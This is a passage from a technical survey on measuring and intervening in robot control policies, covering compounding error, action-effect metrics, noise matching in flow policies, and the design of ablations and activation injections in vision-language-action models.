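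For dynamics that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. They add random noise to the expert's actions during execution but record the intended actions. They leave roughly half the demonstrations noise-free. The noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where deviations grow fastest, so the demonstrations include the most examples of recovery where they are needed. For smooth dynamics and policies, the bound on trajectory error then grows in proportion to the task's length rather than exponentially.

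The practical importance of compounding error is disputed. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested policies on Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. The policy succeeded 28.0% of the time when it chose each action from the current observation and 75.2% when it chose actions in chunks. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an older observation, succeeded 51.6% of the time. Fewer decisions can't explain that gain, because this policy makes as many as the single-step policy. Lazzati and colleagues argue that older observations help because the robot has had less time to drift from the demonstrations. They prove that error growth is bounded by (k+1)^(H/k) for both methods, where k is the length of the chunk or delay in steps, compared with 2ᴴ in the worst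 case for a single-step policy. But if each action directly sets the next position, error grows only quadratically for a single-step policy.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute most of the benefit of chunks to the demonstrators. People pause and act on memory, and a policy that sees only the last frame or two can't reproduce that behaviour one action at a time. When Zeng and colleagues trained policies on experts that acted only on the current state, replanning at every step usually worked best. In a furniture-assembly task, measures to reduce compounding error had a much smaller effect than changing the expert. These results conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that longer chunks help on Tool Hang even with such an expert. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment used too little training data, or that its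 demonstrations were distorted because the expert failed about 30% of the time and only its successful runs were kept.

In intervention studies, varying chunk length is therefore a poor test of amplification by itself. If an ablation does less damage with longer chunks, this may be because changes in action grow more slowly, but longer chunks also change the intact policy in other ways.

### Growth rates measured in manipulation

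Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured growth directly on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At many states, Goyal added a random error to the movement part of one action, usually about as large as the policy's typical prediction error. Goyal then either replayed the remaining actions unchanged or had the policy replan at every step, using the same random numbers for the disturbed and undisturbed copies when replanning. Goyal fitted an exponential rate to the distance between the two copies and counted a deviation as growing or shrinking only if that rate implied at least a doubling or halving over the period measured.

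The table gives the share of states in four tasks when the robot replayed recorded demonstrations without replanning:

| Task | Growing over 24 steps | Shrinking over 24 steps | Growing over 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Tool Hang | 31.3% | 1.4% | 65.6% |
| Coffee machine | 18.4% | 5.5% | 42.0% |
| Open a cabinet | 3.2% | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Deviations typically grew quickly for a few steps and then levelled off. A rate fitted to eight steps would therefore greatly overstate the growth over a whole task. Replanning often stopped the growth but seldom reversed it. With replanning, deviations clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task.

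For most states over 24 steps, the growth factor ρ was close to 1, so an error persisted without growing much. This fits neither the exponential worst case nor the assumption that a single ρ below 1 applies throughout a task. An ablation can still build up a large error, because it can change every action, whereas Goyal disturbed only one. With ρ = 1, these changes add up in proportion to time if they point the same way. The task-specific policies had also learned from demonstrations without any training in recovery, so a walking policy trained with random shoves may well correct deviations much better.

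### From learned imitators to intervened policies

The imitation results apply to interventions if the intact policy is treated as the expert and the intervened policy as the learner. The expert-distribution error then corresponds to the one-step effect averaged over states from the intact policy's rollouts, and the execution error corresponds to the rollout effect. As in imitation learning, a small one-step effect on those states doesn't guarantee a small rollout effect, because the recorded states may not show how the intervened policy responds once the robot has strayed from them.

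The roll-rate ablation in the ANYmal robot is an example of this, because its effect showed only when the robot was pushed. During ordinary walking, the roll rate stays close to its average, just as x₁ stays at zero in the demonstrations above.

The exponential lower bounds apply less directly to intervention studies. They show that every learner of a certain kind does badly on at least one problem, because the demonstrations leave the dynamics uncertain. An intervention study involves one policy on one robot, which need not be the worst case. The 1.05ᴴ bound also covers only smooth, memoryless policies with a restricted form of randomness. This excludes recurrent controllers and may exclude diffusion policies and policies that execute chunks of actions.

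The positive result is more useful here because it reduces the question to whether the intervened policy still stabilises the robot, which a researcher can check. Goyal's method would work for this. The researcher runs the intervened policy twice with the same random numbers, disturbs one action in one of the runs, and measures whether the gap between the runs closes. The result applies only to the kinds of disturbance tested, since a policy can damp a forward push and amplify a sideways one.

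### Contacts as thresholds

The error recursion assumes that a slightly different state leads to a slightly different next state. Contact can break this assumption. A gripper that closes 4 millimetres off centre in one run may still lift the block, while at 6 millimetres in another run a finger may land on top of the block and leave it on the table. No moderate growth factor describes such a jump, and incremental stability also fails because the difference between the two runs doesn't fade.

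Gradual growth and contact thresholds can work together. Suppose a gripper opens 8 centimetres around a block 7 centimetres wide, which leaves a margin of 5 millimetres on either side. The intact policy's sideways error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, so it misses in 1.2% of attempts. An intervention then adds a sideways shift of 0.1 millimetres at each of the 40 steps before the grasp. With these invented numbers, the result depends on the growth factor of the approach:

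| ρ | Shift at the grasp | Missed grasps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 mm | 2.4% |
| 1 | 4 mm | 31% |
| 1.05 | 12 mm | more than 99% |

The effect also depends on how much margin is left. Increasing the shift from 0 to 1 millimetre raises the miss rate by about one percentage point, while increasing it from 3 to 4 millimetres raises it by about fifteen. The same ablation can therefore look unimportant on a small block and essential on a wide one, even if it changes the hand's path equally in both cases.

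Goyal's measurements partly agree with this. Among the four tasks with human demonstrations, the median growth rate was lowest for moving a can (0.009 per step) and highest for Tool Hang (0.026), although Goyal cautions that this doesn't show that difficulty causes the growth. Lazzati and colleagues describe another way contact makes a task fragile. In a drawer-opening task, human demonstrators paused for several steps once the gripper reached the handle. A policy that sees only the current frame can't tell how long it has waited, so it sometimes pulls too early. For most of the task, its prediction error was similar to that of a policy that uses older observations, but it was much higher around that moment. An intervention may likewise do more damage then than during the reach.

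Contact can also reduce deviations. Closing fingers can push a block towards the centre of the grip, and the sides of a hole can guide a peg into place. Goyal attributes the levelling-off of deviations partly to the geometry of the task, which limits how far two runs can separate. In walking, each footstep is a contact, and a foot that lands slightly early may steady the robot or catch on the edge of a stair. Even tiny numerical differences in a simulator can change the outcome of such a contact, so two rollouts of the same policy may diverge without any intervention.

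## Choosing what to measure when the output is a continuous action

A contact can turn a millimetre of hand movement into a missed grasp, so the measured effect of an intervention depends on whether the researcher counts millimetres or grasps. Studies of language models seldom face this choice. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a patch that replaces the Colosseum with the Louvre should raise

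logit("Paris") − logit("Rome").

Both scores have the same units, and a larger difference always means a stronger preference for "Paris". A policy that outputs a list of real numbers gives no such scores to the actions it didn't choose.

### What the language-model tools assume

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists seven conveniences that text models offer. The table shows five of them, with counterexamples from the vision-language-action models (VLAs) that Grant and colleagues tested. The residual stream is the running sum of activations that each transformer layer reads and adds to, and the unembedding matrix converts the stream's final state into logits.

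| Convenience in text models | Counterexample among VLAs |
|---|---|
| One residual stream | GR00T N1.5 has three pathways, and π0.5 has two |
| One unembedding matrix | OpenVLA-OFT ends in a small network that outputs real numbers |
| Layers of one kind | GR00T's action layers alternate between reading the vision-language tokens and reading the state and action tokens |
| One forward pass per output | π0.5 takes ten flow steps to produce 50 actions |
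| A target token to check against | Many different continuous actions may complete the task |

Two common tools depend on the unembedding matrix. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the logit lens applies the matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Direct logit attribution applies the matrix to what a single layer adds. If a policy's last operation is a matrix multiplication, a researcher can do something similar in units of action. In a flow policy, however, each pass outputs a direction in which to change a half-finished action, so the same calculation no longer gives a layer's contribution to the movement. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* also cites the mix of transformer and diffusion components as one reason findings from language models don't transfer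 easily.

Familiar measures of quality can mislead too. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5's activations, averaged over the 50 action positions. The autoencoders reproduced more than 95% of the variance, normally a good fit, but writing the reconstructions back into the policy reduced success from 89.9% to 3.3%.

Some VLAs do output actions as tokens. The original OpenVLA divides each action component into 256 bins, so a logit difference can be computed, but neighbouring bins stand for almost the same movement. A patch can change which of two neighbouring bins has the higher logit with almost no effect on what the robot does.

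### Distance, direction and probability

The simplest measure of a one-step effect is the size of the change in action, Δa. For the arm in Grant and colleagues' tests of π0.5, an action has three components for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Suppose an intervention shifts the hand by 1 centimetre and turns it by 0.1 radians. With distance in metres, the rotation accounts for 99% of the squared length of Δa. With distance in millimetres, it accounts for 0.01%. A weighted norm removes this dependence on units:

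D = √( Σᵢ (Δaᵢ / sᵢ)² ),

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of component i over rollouts of the intact policy. If these are 2 centimetres and 0.2 radians, both changes equal half a standard deviation and D is 0.71.

The weighted norm is a good default for detecting whether an intervention changes the action at all. It can exaggerate changes in components that hardly vary in normal use, because their sᵢ is small. It also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one when several actions would work. For example, if an obstacle stands between the hand and a cup, the hand can pass on either side. An intervention that switches the policy from left to right produces a large D but may do no harm, while an intervention that produces half that D can send the hand into the obstacle.

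Cosine similarity compares directions:

cos(a, a′) = (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖).

Cosine similarity is useful for comparing the direction of movements, but it doesn't measure their size. An ablation that halves every component of an action leaves the cosine at 1, even if the robot then runs out of time. When the robot is nearly still, the cosine can vary widely because a tiny change can reverse a tiny action. The cosine also depends on the units of each component. If the gripper command is −1 in two actions, and the hand moves 0.1 to the left in one and 0.1 to the right in the other, the cosine is 0.98 even though the hand moves in opposite directions.

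A cosine needs a baseline. In 35 rollouts of π0.5 without any injection, Grant and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.90 with a separate rollout of the same task and 0.36 with a rollout of a different task. A cosine of 0.36 is therefore not evidence that an intervention has transferred anything from the other task.

Many policies trained by reinforcement learning output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component, then sample the action from that Gaussian distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an intervention moves the distribution. If σ stays the same, it is

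KL = (μ′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

for each component, and the components add up when the policy samples them independently. Units cancel, which makes KL divergence convenient for comparing joints. But a shift of 0.05 in the mean gives 0.125 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) when σ is 0.1, and 12.5 nats when σ is 0.01. If the researcher runs the policy on its mean action, as people often do after training, the robot receives the same change in command in both cases. KL divergence is therefore a poor basis for comparing policies with different amounts of exploration noise. Flow policies don't provide a μ and σ at all, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

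A critic offers a way round the problem of several good actions. It is a second network that some training methods use to predict future reward. If it rates an action a in a state s, the effect of an intervention is

ΔQ = Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a).

A critic that estimates the value of actions should give similar values for passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and a lower value for driving into it. Many critics used in locomotion training estimate only the value of states, so the researcher has to simulate one step with each action and compare the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

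Most critics estimate the return expected if the intact policy chooses every action after the one being rated. ΔQ therefore estimates the drop in expected return from one altered action, which may be much smaller than the drop from an intervention that continues for the whole rollout. A critic's estimates may also be wrong for actions that the intact policy never took, and an intervention is likely to produce such actions. VLAs trained only on demonstrations usually have no critic.

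### Movement towards a reference, and gradients

When a patch should redirect the robot in a particular way, the closest equivalent of a logit difference is the normalised projection E. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* defines it on the hand positions that a predicted action chunk would produce, and uses it to locate the layers through which a VLA's vision-language part influences its action expert. Let τₒ be the path predicted without the patch, τₚ the path with it, and τᵣ a reference path, such as the one the policy predicts when the instruction names the other object. Then

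E = (τₚ − τₒ) · (τᵣ − τₒ) / ‖τᵣ − τₒ‖².

A value of 0 means no movement in the direction of the reference, and 1 means the full distance. E can also be negative or exceed 1.

Because E is a projection, it misses movement at right angles to the reference shift. If the reference lies 20 centimetres to the left and a patch moves the hand 10 centimetres left and 10 centimetres up, E is 0.5, as it would be without the upward movement. *Causal Analysis* therefore also reports the root-mean-square distance between the patched and unpatched paths. The same layers stood out by both measures. When averaged, E values of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, while distances can't cancel and include noise from every source. E becomes unstable when the reference path is close to the original, because its denominator is then close to zero.

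Computing any of these effects for every layer takes an extra forward pass per layer. Gradient attribution needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate them all. The researcher chooses a single number M that depends on the output and approximates the effect of a patch by

(donor activation − recipient activation) · ∇M,

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the recipient's activation. The approximation assumes that M changes in a straight line as the activation moves from one value to the other. Wulff and Cangelosi checked this against actual patches. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. When they reversed directional words such as "left" and "right", the estimates for several π0.5 layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while the patches had clearly negative effects.

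The choice of M also limits what the result means. Wulff and Cangelosi used the flow-matching loss, which is the squared gap between the direction the network predicts and the one leading to the demonstrated action. If the demonstration goes left and the altered instruction says "right", a policy that obeys the new instruction gets a higher loss. The loss can show that the words affect the action but not whether the policy understood them, as Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge.

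### Why the sampling noise has to match

If the intact run of a diffusion or flow policy starts from noise ε₁ and the intervened run from ε₂, the difference between their actions for the same observation o has two parts:

f′(o, ε₂) − f(o, ε₁) = [f′(o, ε₂) − f(o, ε₂)] + [f(o, ε₂) − f(o, ε₁)].

The measured difference between an action with the intervention and one without it is the sum of the one-step effect and a noise difference that would be there without any intervention. Suppose noise alone spreads the intact policy's actions with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. The difference between two independent samples then has a standard deviation of about 7 millimetres, so measuring an effect of 1 millimetre to within a standard error of half a millimetre takes about 200 pairs. Using the same noise for both actions in a pair makes the noise difference zero.

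Injection can make the mismatch much worse. Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two layers of π0.5's action expert with activations recorded in a donor run. The network then predicted the donor's directions regardless of the half-finished action in front of it. Those directions add up to the donor's action minus the donor's starting noise, so starting from different noise gives

result = donor action + (recipient noise − donor noise).

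When Grant and colleagues reused the donor's noise, the resulting action matched the donor's exactly. With two fresh noise samples, it differed by 2.18 and 3.73, although the action vector had a length of only 1.03. On a physical arm, mismatched noise weakened the injection and made the gripper commands too large. Their simulated injections did not match the noise, which adds an unknown amount of error to the simulation figures below.

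The noise should be the same within a pair but vary between pairs. If every pair used the same noise sample, the hand might always go to the left of an obstacle, and an intervention that matters only on the right would appear to have no effect. *Causal Analysis* repeats each backbone patch with eight noise samples.

### Measures of a whole rollout

Manipulation studies usually measure success, and an intervention's effect is the success rate with it minus the rate without it. Success needs a precise definition. On one simulated pick-and-place benchmark in *Causal Analysis*, the same policy succeeded 57.4% of the time if an episode ended at the first moment of success, and 49.6% if success had to hold at the end. Time limits also matter, because a policy that moves at half speed may fail only because it runs out of steps. The success rate is uninformative when nearly all rollouts succeed or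 nearly all fail.

For walking, time to failure shows whether a robot falls after two seconds or twenty. The calculation has to include rollouts without a fall. Suppose 5 of 100 intact rollouts end in a fall, after 4 seconds on average, and 60 of 100 intervened rollouts do, after 10 seconds on average. Averaging only the times to a fall would suggest that the intervention helps the robot stay up longer. If each rollout without a fall counts as the full 20 seconds of the test, the averages are 19.2 seconds for the intact policy and 14 seconds for the intervened one.

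A recovery rate, the measure used in the ANYmal push tests, applies only to pushes of one size, direction and timing. The researcher also has to define recovery, for example as staying upright for five seconds and returning to the commanded speed.

Dynamic time warping compares the paths of two rollouts that move at different speeds. It matches the points of one path to the points of the other in order, allowing either path to wait. If D(i, j) is the smallest total distance for matching the first i points of path x with the first j points of path y, then

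D(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ + min[ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) ].

Grant and colleagues divide the final total by the number of matched pairs. The method is useful for telling which of two known paths a rollout resembles. It can't detect slowing, because a hand that follows the same path at half speed stays close to that path throughout. The method can also mislead when one rollout ends early.

In Grant and colleagues' cross-task injection experiment, 90.7% of the injected π0.5 rollouts on one set of tasks were closer to the donor than to the recipient when measured by path, and 98.9% were when measured by action cosine. On a set of longer tasks, with only 24 rollouts, the figures were 45.8% and 95.8%. Grant and colleagues attribute the larger gap to rollouts that the injection cut short, and they rely on the cosine. They may be right, but a rollout can also point in the donor's direction at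 most steps and still end up far from the donor's path. Comparing path segments of equal length would help to separate the two explanations.

Event-specific outcomes record whether the hand reached the object, closed on it, lifted it and let go in the right place. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* links internal features to such events by grouping key moments of the hand's motion according to images, robot state and time. Events can reveal an effect that is not visible in the final result. In one direction of Grant and colleagues' test on a real arm, 18 of 26 rollouts counted as the injected task. All 26 began by reaching for that task's object, and the eight that did not count went elsewhere only after failing to grasp it.

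The type of failure can be just as informative. In SmolVLA, injecting activations into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the vision-language part made it stall until time ran out. Success was zero in both cases. Grant and colleagues suggest using this difference to diagnose which part of a VLA has failed, though a stall could have many other causes. They also look for failures that cluster around one layout. On one task, π0.5 failed on every seed in one range of 25 consecutive random seeds but succeeded on 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges, so an average success rate would not have shown where the problem was. Classifying failures takes judgement, so the person doing it should not know which policy produced the rollout.

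### The same injections under different measures

Grant and colleagues' main measure for injection is the override rate, which is meant to show how often the donor's behaviour replaces the behaviour that the prompt requests. At each step t they compute

Δₜ = cos(injected action, donor action) − cos(injected action, recipient action),

where the donor and recipient actions come from rollouts without injection. If Δₜ lies between −τ and τ, with τ = 0.05, the step counts as a tie. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps that favour the donor:

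override rate = Pr( Δₜ > τ, given that |Δₜ| > τ ).

They also report a rate that includes ties, Pr(Δₜ > 0). Although both formulas refer to steps, the confidence intervals in their results correspond to the number of episodes. This matters because hundreds of steps in one episode are far from independent.

| Model | Action cosine, ties excluded | Ties included | Cosine used when ties are included |
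|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | Action |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | Action |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | Velocity of the hand |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | Velocity of the hand |

Whether the override rate includes ties makes little difference for π0.5, where only 0.3% of steps are ties, but a large difference for X-VLA, where 60% are. About 40% of X-VLA's steps clearly resembled the donor, roughly 0.1% clearly resembled the recipient, and the rest resembled both about equally. Its override rate is therefore 99.8% if ties are excluded and 39.5% if they are included. Neither rate alone shows how common ties are, so the share of ties needs to appear next to any override rate. Ties may be common because different tasks often call for similar movements, or because a shared gripper command dominates the cosine similarity.

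Besides using different cosines, the two GR00T figures treat ties differently, and the action cosine figure covers 270 episodes while the velocity cosine figure covers only the 180 with saved trajectories. These differences can't account for the whole gap. Ties make up 5.6% of the velocity results, so excluding them would raise that figure from 6.7% to at most 7.1%. Even if all 90 missing episodes had counted as overrides, the action cosine would still give 36% on the other 180. The prompted task failed in every injected episode, so the injection did disrupt the policy, but whether it also made GR00T follow the donor depends on the measure.

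An override rate near 50% is what one would expect by chance, so it doesn't mean that an injection half worked. When Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same size into π0.5, between 45% and 50% of episodes came out closer to the donor. The rate can also reach 100% without the robot reproducing the donor's behaviour. In one test of π0.5, all 35 episodes counted as overrides, but their mean cosine with the donor was only 0.55. Averaging over different interventions can hide differences between them. SmolVLA's overall rate of 52.1% combines 78.6% for injections into the action expert and 25.6% for injections into the vision-language part.

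### Fixing the primary measure in advance

With this many measures available, a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can support almost any conclusion. A workable rule is to state the claim as a prediction about behaviour, name the most plausible rival explanation, and choose a measure for which they predict different results. Suppose the claim is that a layer carries the target's location, and the rival explanation is that patching the layer merely disrupts the policy. Both predict a lower success rate, so success rate can't be the primary measure. The researcher could instead use the share of rollouts in which the gripper first closes within 3 centimetres of the donor's target, because disruption alone should rarely bring the gripper there.

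For a claim about the network's immediate response, the primary measure can be E or a weighted norm. For a claim about what the robot does, the primary measure should come from rollouts. Before running the intervention, the researcher writes down everything that affects the calculation: the action components and their weights, the treatment of ties, the time limit, the noise samples, and whether steps or episodes are the unit of analysis. Pairs of intact rollouts with different seeds can help set thresholds such as the 3 centimetres, because they show how much the measure varies without an intervention. The results should also include the other measures, labelled as secondary, even those that disagree with the primary one.

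## Choosing the intervention and its timing

An intervention must be defined as precisely as the measure. "Ablate unit 12" doesn't specify what value replaces the unit's activity, when the replacement starts and stops, or how far it moves the activation. These choices can determine whether a robot falls, and a poor choice can make it fall for reasons unrelated to what the unit normally does.

### What to write in

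Suppose two units in a walking policy have activities 2 + cos φ and 2 + sin φ, where φ is the phase of the gait cycle. Plotted against each other, the activities trace a circle of radius 1 around (2, 2), and later layers compute the phase from the position on the circle.

Setting the first unit to zero moves the pair off the circle entirely, because the unit's activity never normally drops below 1. If the robot then falls, the cause may be the unusual input to later layers rather than the missing information. Setting the unit to its average of 2 is a milder change, but the pair then passes through the centre of the circle twice per cycle. Each value is normal on its own there, but the combination never occurs in normal walking.

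Zeroing a whole layer is a much bigger change. Grant and colleagues did this on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites. X-VLA's success rate was between 87.6% and 98.8% on these suites, and zeroing any single layer cut it to 0% on all of them. When every layer appears indispensable, we can't tell from the test what any of them does. Zeroing one action-expert layer did much less damage in SmolVLA. Average success fell by 4 to 11 points on three suites, and from 41.2% to 19.2% on the suite of long tasks.

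An overall mean averages a unit's activation over all recorded behaviour, including standing, turning and stumbling. For a unit that tracks forward speed, that mean might correspond to 1 metre per second, so clamping the unit there while the robot walks at 2 metres per second would give later layers a false speed. A gait-cycle mean, which Rush and colleagues used on the ANYmal, avoids this by averaging only over normal gait cycles. This mean is still a constant, so it removes the unit's rhythm within the cycle as well as its response to disturbances. To remove only the response, a researcher can compute a separate average for each phase of the cycle and set the unit to the average for the current phase. If the robot then walks normally but falls after a push, the unit's response matters for recovery.

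A resampled value comes from a random moment in other rollouts, so the unit takes only values that occur in normal use. The researcher must also choose how often to draw a new value. In the cart example, suppose resampling adds a random amount to the velocity command, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If one draw lasts the whole rollout, the cart's final position has a standard deviation of 0.25. Drawing a new value at every step reduces this to 0.08, because successive draws partly cancel. On a physical robot, redrawing at every step may also make the joints shake.

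Patching copies in many values that the donor produced together, so combinations within the patched layer are natural. The copied values can still conflict with the rest of the network, which is processing the recipient's images and joint readings.

### Replacing an activation or adding a difference

Edits to a sparse autoencoder's features raise a further question, because the autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly. Let h be the activation, z its feature values, Dec(z) the reconstruction and r the part that the autoencoder misses, so that h = Dec(z) + r. A researcher changes some features, which turns z into z′. Replacement writes Dec(z′) into the network and discards r. The alternative is the residual-preserving edit

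h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z) = Dec(z′) + r.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, by Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, uses this form. If the edit multiplies the selected features by α, it simplifies to

h′ = h + (α − 1) × the sum of zᵢdᵢ over the selected features,

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes. With α = 1 the activation stays exactly as it was. Replacement with α = 1 still changes it by −r, so any effect of a replacement mixes the intended edit with the loss of r.

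Researchers who use replacement therefore need a control rollout with the reconstruction and no edit. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu et al., 2026) includes this control for a policy that flies quadrotors. With reconstruction alone, 99.1% of episodes were collision-free, against 99.5% with the intact policy, so replacement was acceptable there. In OpenVLA, however, reconstruction made almost every rollout fail at three of the four layers that Jin and colleagues tested.

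Keeping r also has a drawback. If r contains some of the information that the feature represents, setting the feature to zero removes only part of that information, and the test underestimates how much the policy depends on it.

Jin and colleagues used these edits to find features that matter at particular moments of a task. They first reduced each recorded hand path to the fewest waypoints that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the path. They then grouped each task's waypoints into events, such as a grasp or a release. They scored each feature by how well its activity within five steps of an event matched a pulse, a step up or a step down. A feature whose activity is constant scores zero, even if that activity is high.

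The table shows success after setting one feature to zero for the whole rollout, averaged over the top three or five features in each ranking:

| Site | No edit | Features that change at events | Features most active overall | Random active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
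| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, ranking features by timing identified influential ones that ranking by overall activity missed. In π0.5's action expert, both rankings led to total failure, which provides little evidence about events. One reason may be that setting a feature to zero moves the activation by zᵢdᵢ, so a very active feature produces a larger push than a random one, whatever it represents. (In a separate test at layer 17, pushes of equal size along random directions also lowered success, though by less.) The features in OpenVLA also weren't specific to one task, since suppressing them lowered success by 17.8 points on the task that had supplied the event and by 17.3 points on another.

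The vision-language part matters despite the small effects seen there. When Jin and colleagues zeroed 16 random active features together at its first layer, success on one suite fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. The same edit at layer 16 had almost no effect. The action expert reads from every layer of the vision-language part, so an edit near the end reaches few of the expert's layers. An edit to the last layer's output would reach none, because π0.5 discards that output.

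### One step, a window or the whole episode

Editing a component for one control step shows how quickly the policy recovers from a brief disturbance. Editing it for the whole episode shows whether the policy can do without it, but most of the effect may come from unusual states the robot reaches along the way. Editing it only in a window around an event limits drift into such states and can test whether the component matters at that moment.

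Jin and colleagues compared these durations in π0.5's action expert at layer 17. They took 12 tasks, with 15 starting states each from which the intact policy had succeeded, and set one event-aligned feature to zero:

| When the feature was zero | Success |
|---|---|
| Last 10 steps before completion | 83.9% |
| Last 30 steps before completion | 71.1% |
| An earlier 30-step window | 58.3% |
| Whole rollout | 16.7% |
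| A random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

The earlier window did more damage than the later one of the same length, but timing may not be the only reason. The researchers placed the earlier window where the feature was most active, so the edit also removed more signal. They timed all the windows using a successful rollout of the intact policy. If suppression slows the robot down, a window meant to cover the release may end before the release happens.

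The 91.7% is also a better baseline than 100%. On one task, the intact policy succeeded from all 15 starts, but success was only 26.7% with the random feature suppressed. Either that feature mattered or the intact policy's perfect score was partly luck. Rerunning the intact policy from the same starts would help show which.

A short window can miss the policy's computation if the policy outputs actions in chunks. On Jin and colleagues' physical robot, π0.5 computes a new chunk only every 50 control steps. A ten-step window placed at random would contain no computation four times out of five, and the edit would then do nothing. For such a policy, researchers should measure windows in chunks rather than control steps. Flow policies compute each action over several denoising passes, so researchers also have to state which passes they edit.

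### Matching the donor to the recipient

Injection also creates a timing problem, because the donor's activation at step t reflects the donor's body position at that step, and the recipient may be in a different position by then. Suppose a donor robot takes 25 control steps per gait cycle and the recipient takes 26. After 325 steps, or 6.5 seconds at 50 steps a second, the donor has completed 13 cycles and the recipient 12.5. An activation recorded while the donor's left leg was swinging forward is then injected while the recipient's left leg is supporting its weight.

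Alignment by time ignores this difference and writes the donor's step t into the recipient's step t, as Grant and colleagues do in their injections. The recipient ran past the end of the recording in fewer than 5% of their cross-task episodes, and excluding those episodes on one suite changed the override rate by at most one percentage point. This check addresses recordings that end too early, but not mismatches in the middle of an episode.

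They also injected activations from an ordinary π0.5 rollout into another rollout of the same task. Success hardly changed on two suites (from 93.2% to 91.0% and from 87.6% to 87.5%), but it fell from 92.8% to 88.2% on a third and from 86.0% to 75.2% on the suite of long tasks. Donor and recipient had the same goal, so the injection itself caused this loss. The larger loss on long tasks is consistent with misalignment building up, although long tasks also offer more chances to fail for other reasons. Researchers who inject activations from a different task should run this control first.

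Alignment by phase suits walking. If φ is the recipient's current phase, such as the fraction of the cycle since the left foot last landed, the researcher writes in the donor's activation from the same phase:

recipient's activation at step t ← donor's activation at phase φ(t).

The length of the current cycle isn't known until it ends, so the researcher must estimate the phase φ from the previous cycle or from the joint angles. Aligning by phase also changes what the experiment tests, because the donor supplies the content but the recipient's body controls the timing. This restores part of the feedback that alignment by time removes.

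Most manipulation tasks have no cycle, but the donor and recipient can be aligned by events, such as reaching the cup, closing the gripper or lifting. Each time the recipient reaches one of these events, the donor's recording restarts from the matching point. If the recipient takes longer over a segment than the donor, the researcher needs a rule for the gap, such as letting the policy run unmodified until the next event. The events must also be detectable during the rollout. Jin and colleagues' waypoints don't meet this requirement because finding them requires the complete path, and dynamic time warping in its usual form has the same limitation.

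Hand speed may be a usable signal. *PACE* (2026) describes a method that makes a robot replan when its speed reaches a pronounced minimum. In 89 successful simulated rollouts, 307 of the 385 replanning points (79.7%) matched transitions that people had marked on video without seeing the method's output. This figure doesn't show how many transitions the method missed. An intervened policy may also slow down because it is stuck, and this slowdown would restart the donor's recording at the wrong place.

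The start of a failure can also serve as an event. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to mark where each failed rollout began to go wrong. In 200 simulated failures, the model's mark was within one action chunk of a human's in 80% of cases and within two in 95%. That is accurate enough to compare activations before and after a failure begins, but probably too coarse to align a grasp.

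If donor and recipient differ only in their instruction, the researcher can avoid the alignment problem. At every policy step, the researcher first runs the network on the recipient's current images with the donor's instruction, then patches activations from that pass into the pass that produces the action. Both passes are then based on the same physical situation. This roughly doubles the computation and doesn't work when the donor's scene is different.

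Recurrent memory makes alignment harder, because a memory state reflects the donor's recent past as well as its present. The cell state c of an LSTM layer follows

c(t) = f × c(t−1) + new input,

where f lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the cell retains. If f is 0.9, 35% of a one-step edit is still there ten steps later, so the intervention outlasts its window. Injecting only the layer's output avoids writing to the cell directly, but the cell then keeps accumulating information about the recipient while the rest of the network acts on the donor's activations. Injecting the cell state as well brings in the donor's history, including any stumble it was recovering from. Either way, the description of the experiment has to state which states the researcher overwrote and what the memory contained when the injection stopped. A policy that receives its previous action as input needs the same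 care.

### Why strength has to be swept

Researchers often test a component only by setting it to zero. The simulated rat in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* shows what this can miss. Its controller copies the known wiring of the mammalian spinal cord, in which two cell types called V0v and V0d help the left and right legs to alternate. The researchers multiplied the activity of both types by a factor k while the rat moved at 0.4 metres per second. This has the same immediate effect on the cells that V0v and V0d drive as multiplying the strength of all their outgoing connections by k.

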